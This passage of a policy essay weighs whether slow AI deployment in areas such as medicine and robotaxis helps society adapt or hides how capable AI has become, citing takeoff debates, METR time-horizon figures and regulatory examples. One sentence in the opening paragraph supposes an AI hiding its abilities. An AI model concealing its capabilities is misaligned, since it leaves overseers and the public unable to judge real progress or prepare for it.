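Slow deployment could hide how capable AI has become, leaving society less prepared for advanced systems. In Christiano's gradual takeoff, an economic boom would warn governments before the most dangerous systems arrived, and people could test weaker ones first. Astral Codex Ten explains Yudkowsky's objection that regulation might keep moderately powerful AI out of the economic statistics without stopping extremely powerful AI. The public would then see little change for years before a large, sudden one. An AI that hid its abilities could have the same effect.

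The gap between the AI available and the AI in use can grow quickly. At METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon would double ten times during a three-year wait like the one for Sedasys. Systems available at the end could complete tasks about 1,000 times as long as systems at the start could. The time horizon mainly measures software work, so a medical system would not necessarily improve as much. Hospitals could still face a much larger change than if they had adopted AI in stages.

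Vetoes also restrict lawful users more than criminals, who can use AI without a licence or a billing code. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. A hospital needs nearly every part of its work to function before AI makes it much more productive, while someone using AI to hack a bank may need to break only one part.

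There is a good case that slower deployment helps people adapt. Cunningham and colleagues note that the costs of economic change may rise with its speed, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports rapidly displaced American manufacturing. Courts and regulators also take years to change their rules. Firemen on diesel locomotives were phased out slowly enough for many to retire, which would not have happened if the railways had dismissed them all in 1959.

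Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Washington, D.C., put off robotaxis while it waited for a study that was more than three years late. In Utah, doctors reviewed every prescription renewal, and within five months the state had results and a shorter list of drugs.

Slow deployment has not kept AI progress secret so far. METR publishes its measurements of AI capabilities, and about half of American adults use chatbots. The White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model before AI had caused any economic boom, so officials evidently did not need GDP figures to notice the progress. Keeping models unreleased inside laboratories hides progress better than keeping AI out of hospitals does, and approving more medical software would not reveal those models.

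Slow deployment also gives some people much more time than others. A three-year ban on prescribing by AI gives doctors and pharmacists three years to prepare. Researchers working on advanced AI safety gain time only if the ban also slows AI laboratories. If the ban cut the laboratories' research spending by a quarter and spending then grew at its previous rate, these researchers would gain about three months.
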